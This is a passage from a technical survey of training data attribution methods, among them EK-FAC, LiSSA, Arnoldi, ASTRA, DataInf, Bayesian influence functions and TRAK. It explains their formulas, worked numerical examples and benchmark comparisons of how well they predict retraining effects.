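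Bao and colleagues then tested how well the scores identified sentences that state a given fact. They used BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model whose pretraining data covered nearly all the objects of the tested facts. With weak damping (10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸), the two-stage formula found the right sentences more often than the single-stage formula, gradient dot products or BM25, a standard search method that compares words. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the three gradient-based methods performed similarly, as expected, because heavy damping removes the effect of curvature. Even the best results were far from perfect.

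A training example can also influence an answer without supporting it. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the fine-tuned model dolly-v2-3b answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article said that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and described a very similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article was on the right topic partly because Bao and colleagues had preselected candidates for similarity in meaning to the query.

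### EK-FAC against other methods on a small model

The same study compared EK-FAC with other methods on a single-stage task. The model was a small transformer trained on newspaper text, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. Bao and colleagues ranked 500 training examples for each of ten queries. Their reference was conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that works on the same formula without assuming a Kronecker structure. It took 914 seconds per query.

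| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | One-off preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi | 0.071 | 3.35 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

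Arnoldi approximates the inverse from a limited number of eigenvectors, and TRAK compresses the gradients of several trained models. EK-FAC was the most accurate of the approximations, and its total time was lower than the reference's from the fifth query onward. Its correlation of 0.61 is only moderate, though, for such a small model. LiSSA was slower than conjugate gradient and less accurate than EK-FAC. EK-FAC matched LiSSA in the tests by Grosse and colleagues, but this may therefore not be a demanding standard.

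All the correlations in the table measure agreement with one solution of the influence formula, not with the results of retraining. This puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because it is designed to predict the outputs of retrained models.

Leaving out the attention layers lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.52 and saved little time. Those layers held 25% of the parameters in the analysis but contributed 14.5% of the total influence, and Bao and colleagues concluded that using the MLP layers alone is reasonable for large models. Many researchers still do this. *Steering by Influence* covers only MLP weights, on the grounds that factual associations lie mostly there, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also covers only MLP weights, using Kronfluence, a software package for EK-FAC influence scores. *Under the Influence* includes every linear layer except the final one, which produces the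 token predictions.

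## Iterative solvers, closed forms and sampling as ways around the inverse

EK-FAC is fast because it assumes a structure for the curvature matrix, but extra computation cannot remove the resulting error. An iterative solver works without this assumption, improving a guess at the inverse-curvature product step by step, and with enough steps it gets as close to the exact answer as we like. A recent method combines such a solver with EK-FAC. Other methods replace the inverse with a closed-form expression suited to small fine-tuned layers, or with random sampling of the parameters.

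### LiSSA and its thousands of steps

Koh and Liang tried two solvers. Conjugate gradient goes through the whole training set at every step, which makes it slow on large datasets. LiSSA (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm), which Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan had developed for optimisation, can work from a single training example per step, and Koh and Liang found it significantly faster.

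LiSSA uses the geometric series. For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and the same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. A step size α shrinks the damped curvature matrix until its largest eigenvalue is at most 1. If v is the query gradient, adding up the series one term at a time gives the recursion

x_{k+1} = x_k + α [v − (G + λI) x_k].

The bracket measures how far x_k is from solving (G + λI)x = v. When x_k equals the inverse-curvature product, the bracket is zero and x_k stops changing. In practice, each step estimates G from a small random batch, and this estimate is correct on average.

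Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction with curvature σ by 1 − α(σ + λ), so directions with higher curvature converge faster. A larger step size α would speed up the slow directions, but too large a step would make the steepest ones diverge. If the damped curvatures σ + λ range from 0.01 to 10 and α is 0.1, the steepest direction converges in one step. Along the flattest direction, each step multiplies the error by 0.999, so reducing it to 1% of its initial value takes about 4,600 steps.

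The iteration needs memory for only a few vectors as long as the parameter list, because automatic differentiation can multiply G by a vector without forming G. However, each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient on the same batch. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps, repeated this 10 times and averaged the results. For a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of retraining. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. Running that many steps takes little compute for a linear classifier but a lot for a language model with billions of parameters.

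Stopping LiSSA early saves time but damps the scores more heavily than the user chose. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after J steps gives roughly the result of a full run with 1/(αJ) added to the damping. In the example, the correct multiplier along the flattest direction is 1/0.01 = 100, but after 100 steps LiSSA has reached only 9.5, close to the 9.1 that an extra damping of 0.1 would give.

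A small random batch can have far higher curvature along some direction than the full dataset, so a step size that is safe for G can overshoot. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, showed both in theory and in experiments that LiSSA may fail to converge if the batches are too small. They derived suitable settings from the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). With these settings and enough damping, LiSSA can still run on large models. They recommend it mainly as a check on methods that need less compute.

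### The Arnoldi method and the directions it drops

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, avoided a separate solver run for each query by using Arnoldi iteration to find the most important curvature directions once. Arnoldi iteration repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the curvature matrix, which stretches the vector most along the directions of highest curvature. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After 200 multiplications, for example, this gives 200 directions and a 200 × 200 matrix that describes the curvature within them. The eigenvectors of this small matrix give approximations to the dominant eigenvectors of the full one. The method keeps the leading ones, projects each gradient onto them, and divides each coordinate by the corresponding eigenvalue.

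The influence formula divides by curvature, so it gives the most weight to low-curvature directions, which this method discards. With damped curvatures of 10 and 0.01, the exact formula turns the gradient (1, 1) into (0.1, 100). Keeping only the high-curvature direction gives (0.1, 0).

Wang and colleagues used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, to measure the effect of discarding low-curvature directions. They solved for the inverse-curvature product iteratively, then kept only its components along directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered in stages from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was much lower when only the high-curvature directions remained. They set the damping to just 10⁻⁴ to make the effect visible, so the drop in LDS may be smaller at ordinary settings. Still, the result helps explain why Arnoldi did so badly in the comparison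 by Bao and colleagues. Once EK-FAC proved practical for language models, Arnoldi and LiSSA became mainly baselines for newer methods.

### ASTRA: correcting EK-FAC with a solver

EK-FAC gives a quick but biased answer, while LiSSA gives an unbiased one slowly. ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, uses the EK-FAC matrix P to rescale each step of the solver:

x_{k+1} = x_k + α (P + λI)⁻¹ [v − (G + λI) x_k].

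P is called a preconditioner. If x starts at zero and α is 1, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. The bracket contains the full Gauss-Newton matrix, including the entries between layers that EK-FAC ignores, and is zero only at the exact solution. Errors in P therefore affect how fast the solver converges, but not the solution it reaches.

Rescaling reduces the number of steps because the speed then depends on the ratio of each true curvature to its EK-FAC estimate, not on the curvatures themselves. If EK-FAC has the right directions and its estimate of each damped curvature is off by a factor of at most 3, the ratios lie between 1/3 and 3. With α = 1/3, each step then reduces the error in the slowest direction to 8/9 of its previous value. The error falls to 1% in about 40 steps, compared with 4,600 without rescaling in the earlier example, where the curvatures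 differed by a factor of 1,000.

The problem is harder on real networks, because EK-FAC also gets the directions wrong and the batches are noisy. Wang and colleagues ran ASTRA for 200 steps on most tasks and 300 on GPT-2, a small language model. ASTRA was also easier to tune than the solver without preconditioning. A step size of 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four tasks where they compared the two, while the best step size without preconditioning ranged from 0.01 to 1. All queries share one set of EK-FAC matrices, so each query adds a few hundred matrix-vector products on small batches.

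They compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on multilayer perceptrons for two tabular and two image datasets, on the convolutional network ResNet-9, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For each task they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained on each half with 10 to 100 random seeds, for a total of 1,000 to 10,000 training runs. Averaging over seeds removes much of the noise in earlier tests. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings, and in many of them it scored around 0.5. Ensembling, or averaging the scores from several separately trained models, often raised this to 0.6. For the perceptron on FashionMNIST, most of the benefit appeared only with ensembling, which suggests that randomness in training was a bigger obstacle there than the solver.

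The largest gain was on ResNet-9, trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where ensembled ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. Some of that difference may be due to ensembling if the EK-FAC figure comes from a single model. EK-FAC can also be expected to do badly here because of how it handles convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. For these layers, it additionally assumes that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position. Neighbouring patches of a photograph violate the first assumption.

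These results show that the accuracy of the inverse matters a good deal when influence estimates are tested by an LDS averaged over seeds, which is a more forgiving test than matching one retrained network. This changes the explanation for why influence estimates fail, because Bae and colleagues had attributed most of the discrepancy with retraining to causes other than solver error.

### DataInf: a closed form for low-rank fine-tuning

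Many users fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen layer. At rank 4, a 4,096 × 4,096 layer then has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an influence formula for such models that requires neither a solver nor eigenvectors.

They treat each layer separately and approximate its curvature by the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of training example i for that layer. Their key step is to swap the inverse and the average:

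((1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each matrix on the right is a multiple of the identity plus a single outer product, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse directly:

(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)).

The inverse-curvature product for a query gradient v is then

(1/λ) [v − (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢᵀv) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²) · gᵢ].

This takes one pass over the gradients and needs memory for only a few vectors. On one text classification dataset, Kwon and colleagues computed 4,500 influence scores in 13 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the formula without the swap.

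Averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average introduces an error, because the inverse of an average is generally smaller than the average of the inverses. For a single parameter with λ = 0.1 and two examples whose squared gradients are 0 and 2, the average curvature is 1, so the correct multiplier is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. DataInf averages 1/0.1 and 1/2.1 and gets 5.24, mostly because the example with zero gradient has an inverse of 10.

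With many parameters, the same effect limits how much curvature DataInf can correct for. The exact inverse equals (1/λ)(I − G(G + λI)⁻¹), so along a direction with curvature σ it removes a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of the gradient before dividing by λ. The sum of these fractions over all directions is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which curvature still matters after damping. In DataInf, the corresponding fractions sum to the average of ‖gᵢ‖²/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), which is always less than 1. Suppose a layer has 100 directions with curvature 9λ. The exact formula removes 90% of the gradient along each of them, but DataInf removes less than 1% on average, so the result is little more than a dot product of gradients. The swap therefore causes the least error when damping is heavy or most gradients share one dominant direction, and the most when curvature is spread over many directions.

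Kwon and colleagues proved a related but cruder result, an upper bound on the error, and this bound grows with the square of the number of trained parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend DataInf for LoRA. On RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the comparison, the correlation between DataInf's scores and those from the unswapped formula generally fell as the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 4. At rank 1 the correlation was 0.64 on one dataset, against 0.50 for the dot product.

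Two details of this test favour DataInf. LiSSA's correlation was only 0.45, but it ran for just 10 steps, far too few for a fair comparison. The curvature matrix also uses the dataset's labels, which makes it the empirical Fisher that Kunstner and colleagues had criticised. The reference scores use the same matrix, so the correlation does not measure any error from that choice.

### Influence as a covariance between losses

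Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, dispense with the inverse altogether. They consider a cloud of parameter settings around the trained parameters θˢ, in which settings with lower training loss are more probable:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²).

The last term keeps the parameter distribution close to θˢ, which makes the method local. The method now averages the query f over this distribution, and the influence of a training example is the derivative of that average with respect to the example's weight.

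To find the derivative, multiply the loss on z by a weight w. Raising w slightly lowers the probability of settings where the loss on z is above its average and raises it where the loss is below. The logarithm of the probability changes at the rate −(L(z, θ) − average of L(z, θ)). Multiplying this rate by f(θ) and averaging over the cloud gives

influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ)).

If f is the loss on a test example, the score depends on whether that loss and the loss on z rise and fall together as the parameters vary. If they do, giving z more weight should reduce the test loss.

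The classical formula is a special case. Near a well-behaved minimum, the sampled parameters are approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix (NH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Replacing both losses with linear approximations then makes their covariance equal to 1/N times the damped influence function, with damping γ/N. The full covariance also includes the effects of the two losses' curvature, which the classical formula omits.

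Kreer and colleagues draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from θˢ, each step is

θ ← θ − (ε/2) [c ∇J_B(θ) + γ(θ − θˢ)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where J_B is the average loss on a random batch. The definition of the cloud implies c = N, but in practice they tune it. For an image classifier with 47,500 training images they used 200, which makes the cloud much wider than the definition implies. After each step they record the loss on every candidate training example and every query. When several such chains have finished, the covariance between two columns of recorded losses gives the influence score.

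This procedure needs no per-example gradients and works for any differentiable model, including layer types that EK-FAC does not cover. It can also score the influence between individual tokens with little extra computation, because a language model already computes a loss for each token. In the open model Pythia-2.8B, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" rose and fell together, as did those on "3" and "three".

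Sampling requires a forward pass (running the model without computing gradients) on every candidate example for every sample. Kreer and colleagues report that at 2.8 billion parameters their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, with the same peak GPU memory. But they scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries, using 2,000 samples, while EK-FAC first had to fit its matrices on a million examples. Scanning 10 million sequences, as Grosse and colleagues did, would take 20 billion forward passes. A gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the same compute could calculate all 10 million gradients more than 600 times. The method is therefore better suited to a short list of candidates than to a search through pretraining data.

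On a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones. Both were more accurate than the gradient dot product. Of the two, EK-FAC was about five times faster at this size. The scores varied substantially when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. Matching EK-FAC on a convolutional network is also a modest result, because ASTRA improved considerably on EK-FAC for the same type of network.

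On language the method did worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, retrained it on 100 random halves of the data, and obtained these scores:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 was the best result they found in a wide search over sampler settings. They compute each correlation across queries for one retrained model, not across retrained models for one query, so these values can't be compared with most other LDS results. They attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better samplers to close it. This is possible, because better algorithms can reduce sampling error but not the structural error of EK-FAC. But standard convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks. Also, γ and c are part of the definition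 of the cloud, so changing them changes the quantity that the method estimates.

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the only evidence is running time and examples, and no retraining test exists. In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Kreer and colleagues give the current limits as about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters, and list how to choose the settings as an open problem.

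### Which approximation does the damage

Comparing complete methods does not show which of their approximations matter, so Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) introduced the approximations one at a time in *Better Hessians Matter*. They began with the exact Hessian, replaced it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, deleted the entries between layers (block Gauss-Newton), then switched to EK-FAC and finally to K-FAC. At each stage they measured the LDS and the approximation error, which is how far a gradient is from its original value after being multiplied by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian.

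This was possible only because the networks were tiny. They were multilayer perceptrons with at most about 10,000 parameters, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. Every setting still required 5,000 training runs, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

More accurate curvature generally went with a higher LDS across the settings. The exact Hessian did as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better, followed by block Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Each cell in the table gives one replacement's percentage share of the total change between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, first for the added error and then for the lost LDS.

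| Layers, width, passes over the data | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | To block Gauss-Newton | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1, 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
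| 1, 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC adds the most error in six of the eight settings. Since EK-FAC avoids this error with little extra computation, there is little reason to use plain K-FAC for influence scores.

An approximation's share of the error often differs from its share of the lost LDS. After 10 passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounts for only 4% of the error but 72% of the lost LDS. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the curvature of the network itself, which is large early in training and fades as the model fits its data. In several other settings, deleting the entries between layers lowers LDS the most, although it adds only a modest share of the error. ASTRA can recover the LDS lost by deleting these entries because its solver uses the full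 Gauss-Newton matrix, but it cannot recover the LDS lost by replacing the Hessian.

Longer training reduced the error, raised the LDS of every method and made the differences between methods small. The large shares in the row for 1,000 passes are therefore shares of a small total. Greater depth increased the error and lowered the LDS of every method. In deeper networks, the entries between layers were larger, and the eigenvectors that K-FAC and EK-FAC share matched the true ones less well. Correcting the eigenvalues cannot fix this mismatch. Width had much less effect than depth.

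It is uncertain whether this pattern holds in large models, which are far deeper and wider. Hong and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or transformers. Instead of damping, they ignored every direction with curvature below 10⁻⁴, and they did not vary this cutoff. Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions contribute substantially to the LDS, so another cutoff, or ordinary damping, could change the shares.

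## TRAK: attribution from randomly projected gradients

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) shortens each gradient to a few thousand numbers, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 alongside the linear datamodeling score (LDS). TRAK treats the trained network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good way to estimate leave-one-out effects since 1981.

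### Leave-one-out effects in logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts which of two classes an example belongs to from a weighted sum of its inputs, θᵀx. If we flip the sign of the inputs for one of the classes, the probability of the correct label is pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀxᵢ)) for every example, and the loss is −log pᵢ. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, and the Hessian of the total loss is

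C = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) xⱼxⱼᵀ.

At the trained parameters, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Deleting example i upsets this balance by (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, and one Newton step on the remaining data estimates where the new optimum lies. The Hessian of the remaining data is C minus a single outer product, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse from C⁻¹. For the query f = θᵀx, the estimated effect of having example i in the training set is

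f(θ̂) − f(θ̂ without i) ≈ xᵀC⁻¹xᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀC⁻¹xᵢ is the example's leverage.

Suppose we toss a coin 40 times and get 30 heads. The model has one parameter, the log-odds of heads, and training sets it to log 3. Each head has p = 0.75 and each tail p = 0.25, C is 40 × 0.1875 = 7.5, and every toss has a leverage of 0.025. We estimate with the formula that one head raises the parameter by 0.0342, and the exact figure is 0.0339. One tail lowers it by an estimated 0.1026, and the exact figure is 0.1054. A tail has about three times the effect of a head because the model gives it a lower probability, which makes 1 − p three times as large.

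*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proved that this step adds negligible error within TRAK, at least for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The larger errors come from turning a neural network into a logistic regression of manageable size.

### Linearising the network

TRAK starts from a trained network and a model output f, and replaces f with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters:

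f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ̂) + ∇f(z, θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂).

The approximation is linear in θ, so the network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients gᵢ = ∇f(zᵢ, θ̂). Each example also has its own constant term, but that term affects the Newton formula only through pᵢ, which TRAK takes from the real network.

This step assumes that the gradients would stay about the same if the training set changed. Research on the neural tangent kernel, the table of dot products between the gradients of different examples, suggests that this assumption can be reasonable for networks with many parameters. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is this table computed at the end of training. But the gradients can change quickly early in training, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK does not model that stage.

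The choice of f also matters, because logistic regression has only two classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Treating every pair of classes as a separate problem would require about a million regressions. Park and colleagues instead use

f = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is exactly the loss of a two-class logistic regression that separates "correct" from "incorrect". One regression is therefore enough for any number of classes. This requires the correct label of the query as well as those of the training examples.

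The loss would be a poor choice for f because it flattens as the network becomes confident. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss falls only from 0.105 to 0.010, while log(p/(1 − p)) rises from 2.2 to 4.6. Linearising log(p/(1 − p)) is still an approximation, even for the simplest classifier, when there are three or more classes, because the function is then curved in the weights. For language models that fill in masked words, Park and colleagues sum the same function over the masked tokens.

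### Projecting and scoring

TRAK next multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix P, whose entries come from a normal distribution, to get a vector of only k numbers:

φᵢ = Pᵀgᵢ.

In the 2023 experiments, k ranged from 1,000 to 20,000. The projection approximately preserves dot products between gradients, as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees for a large enough k (the next section discusses how large). TRAK assumes that only these dot products matter. Park and colleagues support this assumption by pointing out that if training takes very small steps and the gradients stay fixed, the network's outputs depend on the gradients only through their dot products. For 300 million parameters and a k of 1,024, P would fill more than a terabyte, so their software generates its entries as needed instead of storing them.

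TRAK then applies the Newton formula to the projected gradients, with two simplifications. It leaves out the leverage term in the denominator and the weights pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in the matrix. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients, and Q is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − pᵢ, the scores of all training examples for a query z are

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ is only k × k, so an ordinary computer program can invert it. Park and colleagues tested variants of the formula on CIFAR-2, which consists of the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10.

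| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| Simplified formula | 0.499 |
| With the leverage term | 0.499 |
| With the weights p(1 − p) | 0.403 |
| With both | 0.430 |
| Without the factor 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Without the matrix inverse, the score is little more than a dot product of gradients and loses almost all of its accuracy. The theoretical formula also includes the weights p(1 − p), but they make the scores worse in practice, possibly because they are close to zero for every example the network has fitted confidently, so the matrix depends on a few difficult examples.

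For a single model, this score is an influence function. The loss gradient of a training example is −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ, and the Gauss-Newton matrix is (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ. Substituting both into the influence formula gives

N · g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ)⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Projecting the gradients and dropping the weights turns this into N times the TRAK score, and the factor N does not affect the ranking. TRAK adds no damping, because ΦᵀΦ is normally invertible when k is smaller than the number of training examples, and the projection itself regularises. Unlike EK-FAC, TRAK keeps the correlations between layers, since the projection mixes the gradients of all layers.

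### Averaging and thresholding

Two networks trained on the same data can behave differently because of the random seed, and scores for training examples cannot account for that difference. TRAK therefore trains M models, each on a random half of the data, computes the scores for each with its own random projection, and averages the scores. This assumes that the differences between runs are noise that averaging removes.

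Training each model on a random half of the data helps with duplicates. If the training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one barely changes a model trained on the full set. But a random half that contains one copy lacks the other about half the time, so the average over models reflects the image's effect. Strictly, the Newton formula applies only to examples the model trained on, but Park and colleagues got marginally better results by using every model to score the whole training set.

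TRAK averages the factors 1 − pᵢ across models separately from the rest of the formula, then multiplies the two averages. Averaging the finished scores is simpler but lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.416. Tong and colleagues show that the two results differ by the covariance across models between 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula. This covariance generally does not vanish as the number of models M grows, so separate averaging can distort the size of the scores however many models are used, even where it improves their ranking.

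The last step is soft thresholding, which moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets scores smaller than that amount to zero. This step is based on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples. Park and colleagues found that it helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 nonzero scores per query, slightly fewer than the 1,300 training images in an average class. For CIFAR-10, they chose the number by cross-validation on the models already trained for the ensemble.

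### The 2023 evaluation

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, a method that estimates attribution scores directly from retraining. *Datamodels* (2022) describes how to train many models on random subsets of the training data and, for each query, fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which examples were in the subset. The regression coefficients are the attribution scores, and a penalty on their absolute values makes many of them zero. On CIFAR-10 subsets held out from the fit, the predictions almost perfectly matched the average outputs of retrained networks. Additive scores can therefore describe these networks well, but estimating them took up to 300,000 training runs in Park and colleagues' experiments.

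The evaluation used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the language model BERT on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. For each task, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half, and averaged their outputs. They computed the LDS over 2,000 queries. The table gives times in minutes on one A100 processor, including the time to train the models that each method needs.

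| Task | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| | Influence function (LiSSA) | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| | Influence function (LiSSA) | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
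| | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| | Influence function (LiSSA) | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |

TRAK had a higher LDS than datamodels in 125 to 275 times less computing time, although datamodels can overtake it with enough additional training runs. The two methods' scores for individual examples are only weakly correlated. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK with an ensemble of 100 models, 0.03 for the influence function, and zero for TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in the training run.

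The comparison with influence functions is less fair than the one with datamodels. Park and colleagues computed the influence function estimates for the last layer only, because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer as well, its LDS on QNLI with 100 models fell from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as the 0.19 they report for the influence function. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore comes from using the whole network's gradients. The table also predates the use of EK-FAC for influence functions on language models, so it compares TRAK with weaker estimates than those available now.

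Noise from retraining also lowers the scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that, with R models averaged per subset, this noise divides the correlation by √(1 + ν/R), where ν is the variance from random seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset. They estimated a typical ν of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI. With five models per subset, the measured LDS is about 77% of its noise-free value on CIFAR-10 and 98% on QNLI. TRAK's 0.271 on CIFAR-10 would be roughly 0.35 without this noise. The correction is the same for every method on a task, so it does not change their ranking, but it accounts for some of the difference between tasks.

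Park and colleagues also took 50 facts that the language model mT5-small had learned during fine-tuning and retrained it without the 500 texts that TRAK ranked highest for each fact. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34%. Removing the texts that the search method BM25 ranked highest lowered it by 10%, and removing all the texts labelled as stating the facts lowered it by 12%. Yet BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the labelled texts. Evidently, a text that states a fact is not always one that the model needed in order to learn it.

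In a similar test with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, Park and colleagues removed the 400 training examples ranked highest by TRAK for one image-caption pair, less than 0.5% of the training set. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 examples most similar to the pair according to CLIP.

### The cost of an ensemble

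TRAK's accuracy depends heavily on the number of models in the ensemble. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. Even with one model, TRAK scored higher than the earlier gradient-based methods that Park and colleagues tested.

Vary and colleagues give a formula for this growth. Each model's scores contain a signal common to all models and noise specific to that model, and averaging M models divides the variance of the noise by M. The LDS is then approximately

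LDS with M models ≈ L / √(1 + c/M),

where L is the LDS of an unlimited ensemble and c is the ratio of noise to signal variance for one model. Fitting this to the CIFAR-2 results for one and five models gives a c of about 33 and predicts an LDS of 0.48 for 100 models, close to the measured 0.516. The fit is rough, but it implies that nearly all the variation in a single model's predictions is noise.

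The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of a large ensemble before training it. For most of the methods that Vary and colleagues tested, two models were enough to forecast the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008. TRAK scores from single models were noisier, and on CIFAR-10 the forecast for TRAK needed five models.

Twenty extra training runs take minutes for a small image classifier, but for a large language model, 20 runs on half the data would take about ten times as much compute as the original training. A laboratory with only enough compute to train its model once therefore cannot use TRAK in the form that produced the results in the table. Later studies often test the single-model and ensemble forms separately. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) evaluates TRAK both with the final checkpoint of one model and with ten models trained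 on random halves of the data, and *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) distinguishes a "retraining-free" version from the ensemble.

Checkpoints saved from the same training run can replace some of the separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues computed scores from 100 checkpoints and varied the number of runs that supplied them. The LDS was 0.355 with 100 separate runs, 0.350 with ten and 0.329 with five. They tested no fewer than five runs, so these results do not show how well checkpoints from a single run would do. Stopping each run early also saves computation. With 100 models and k = 1,000, the LDS was only 0.100 after one pass over the data, but 0.265 after 10 and 0.308 after 25.

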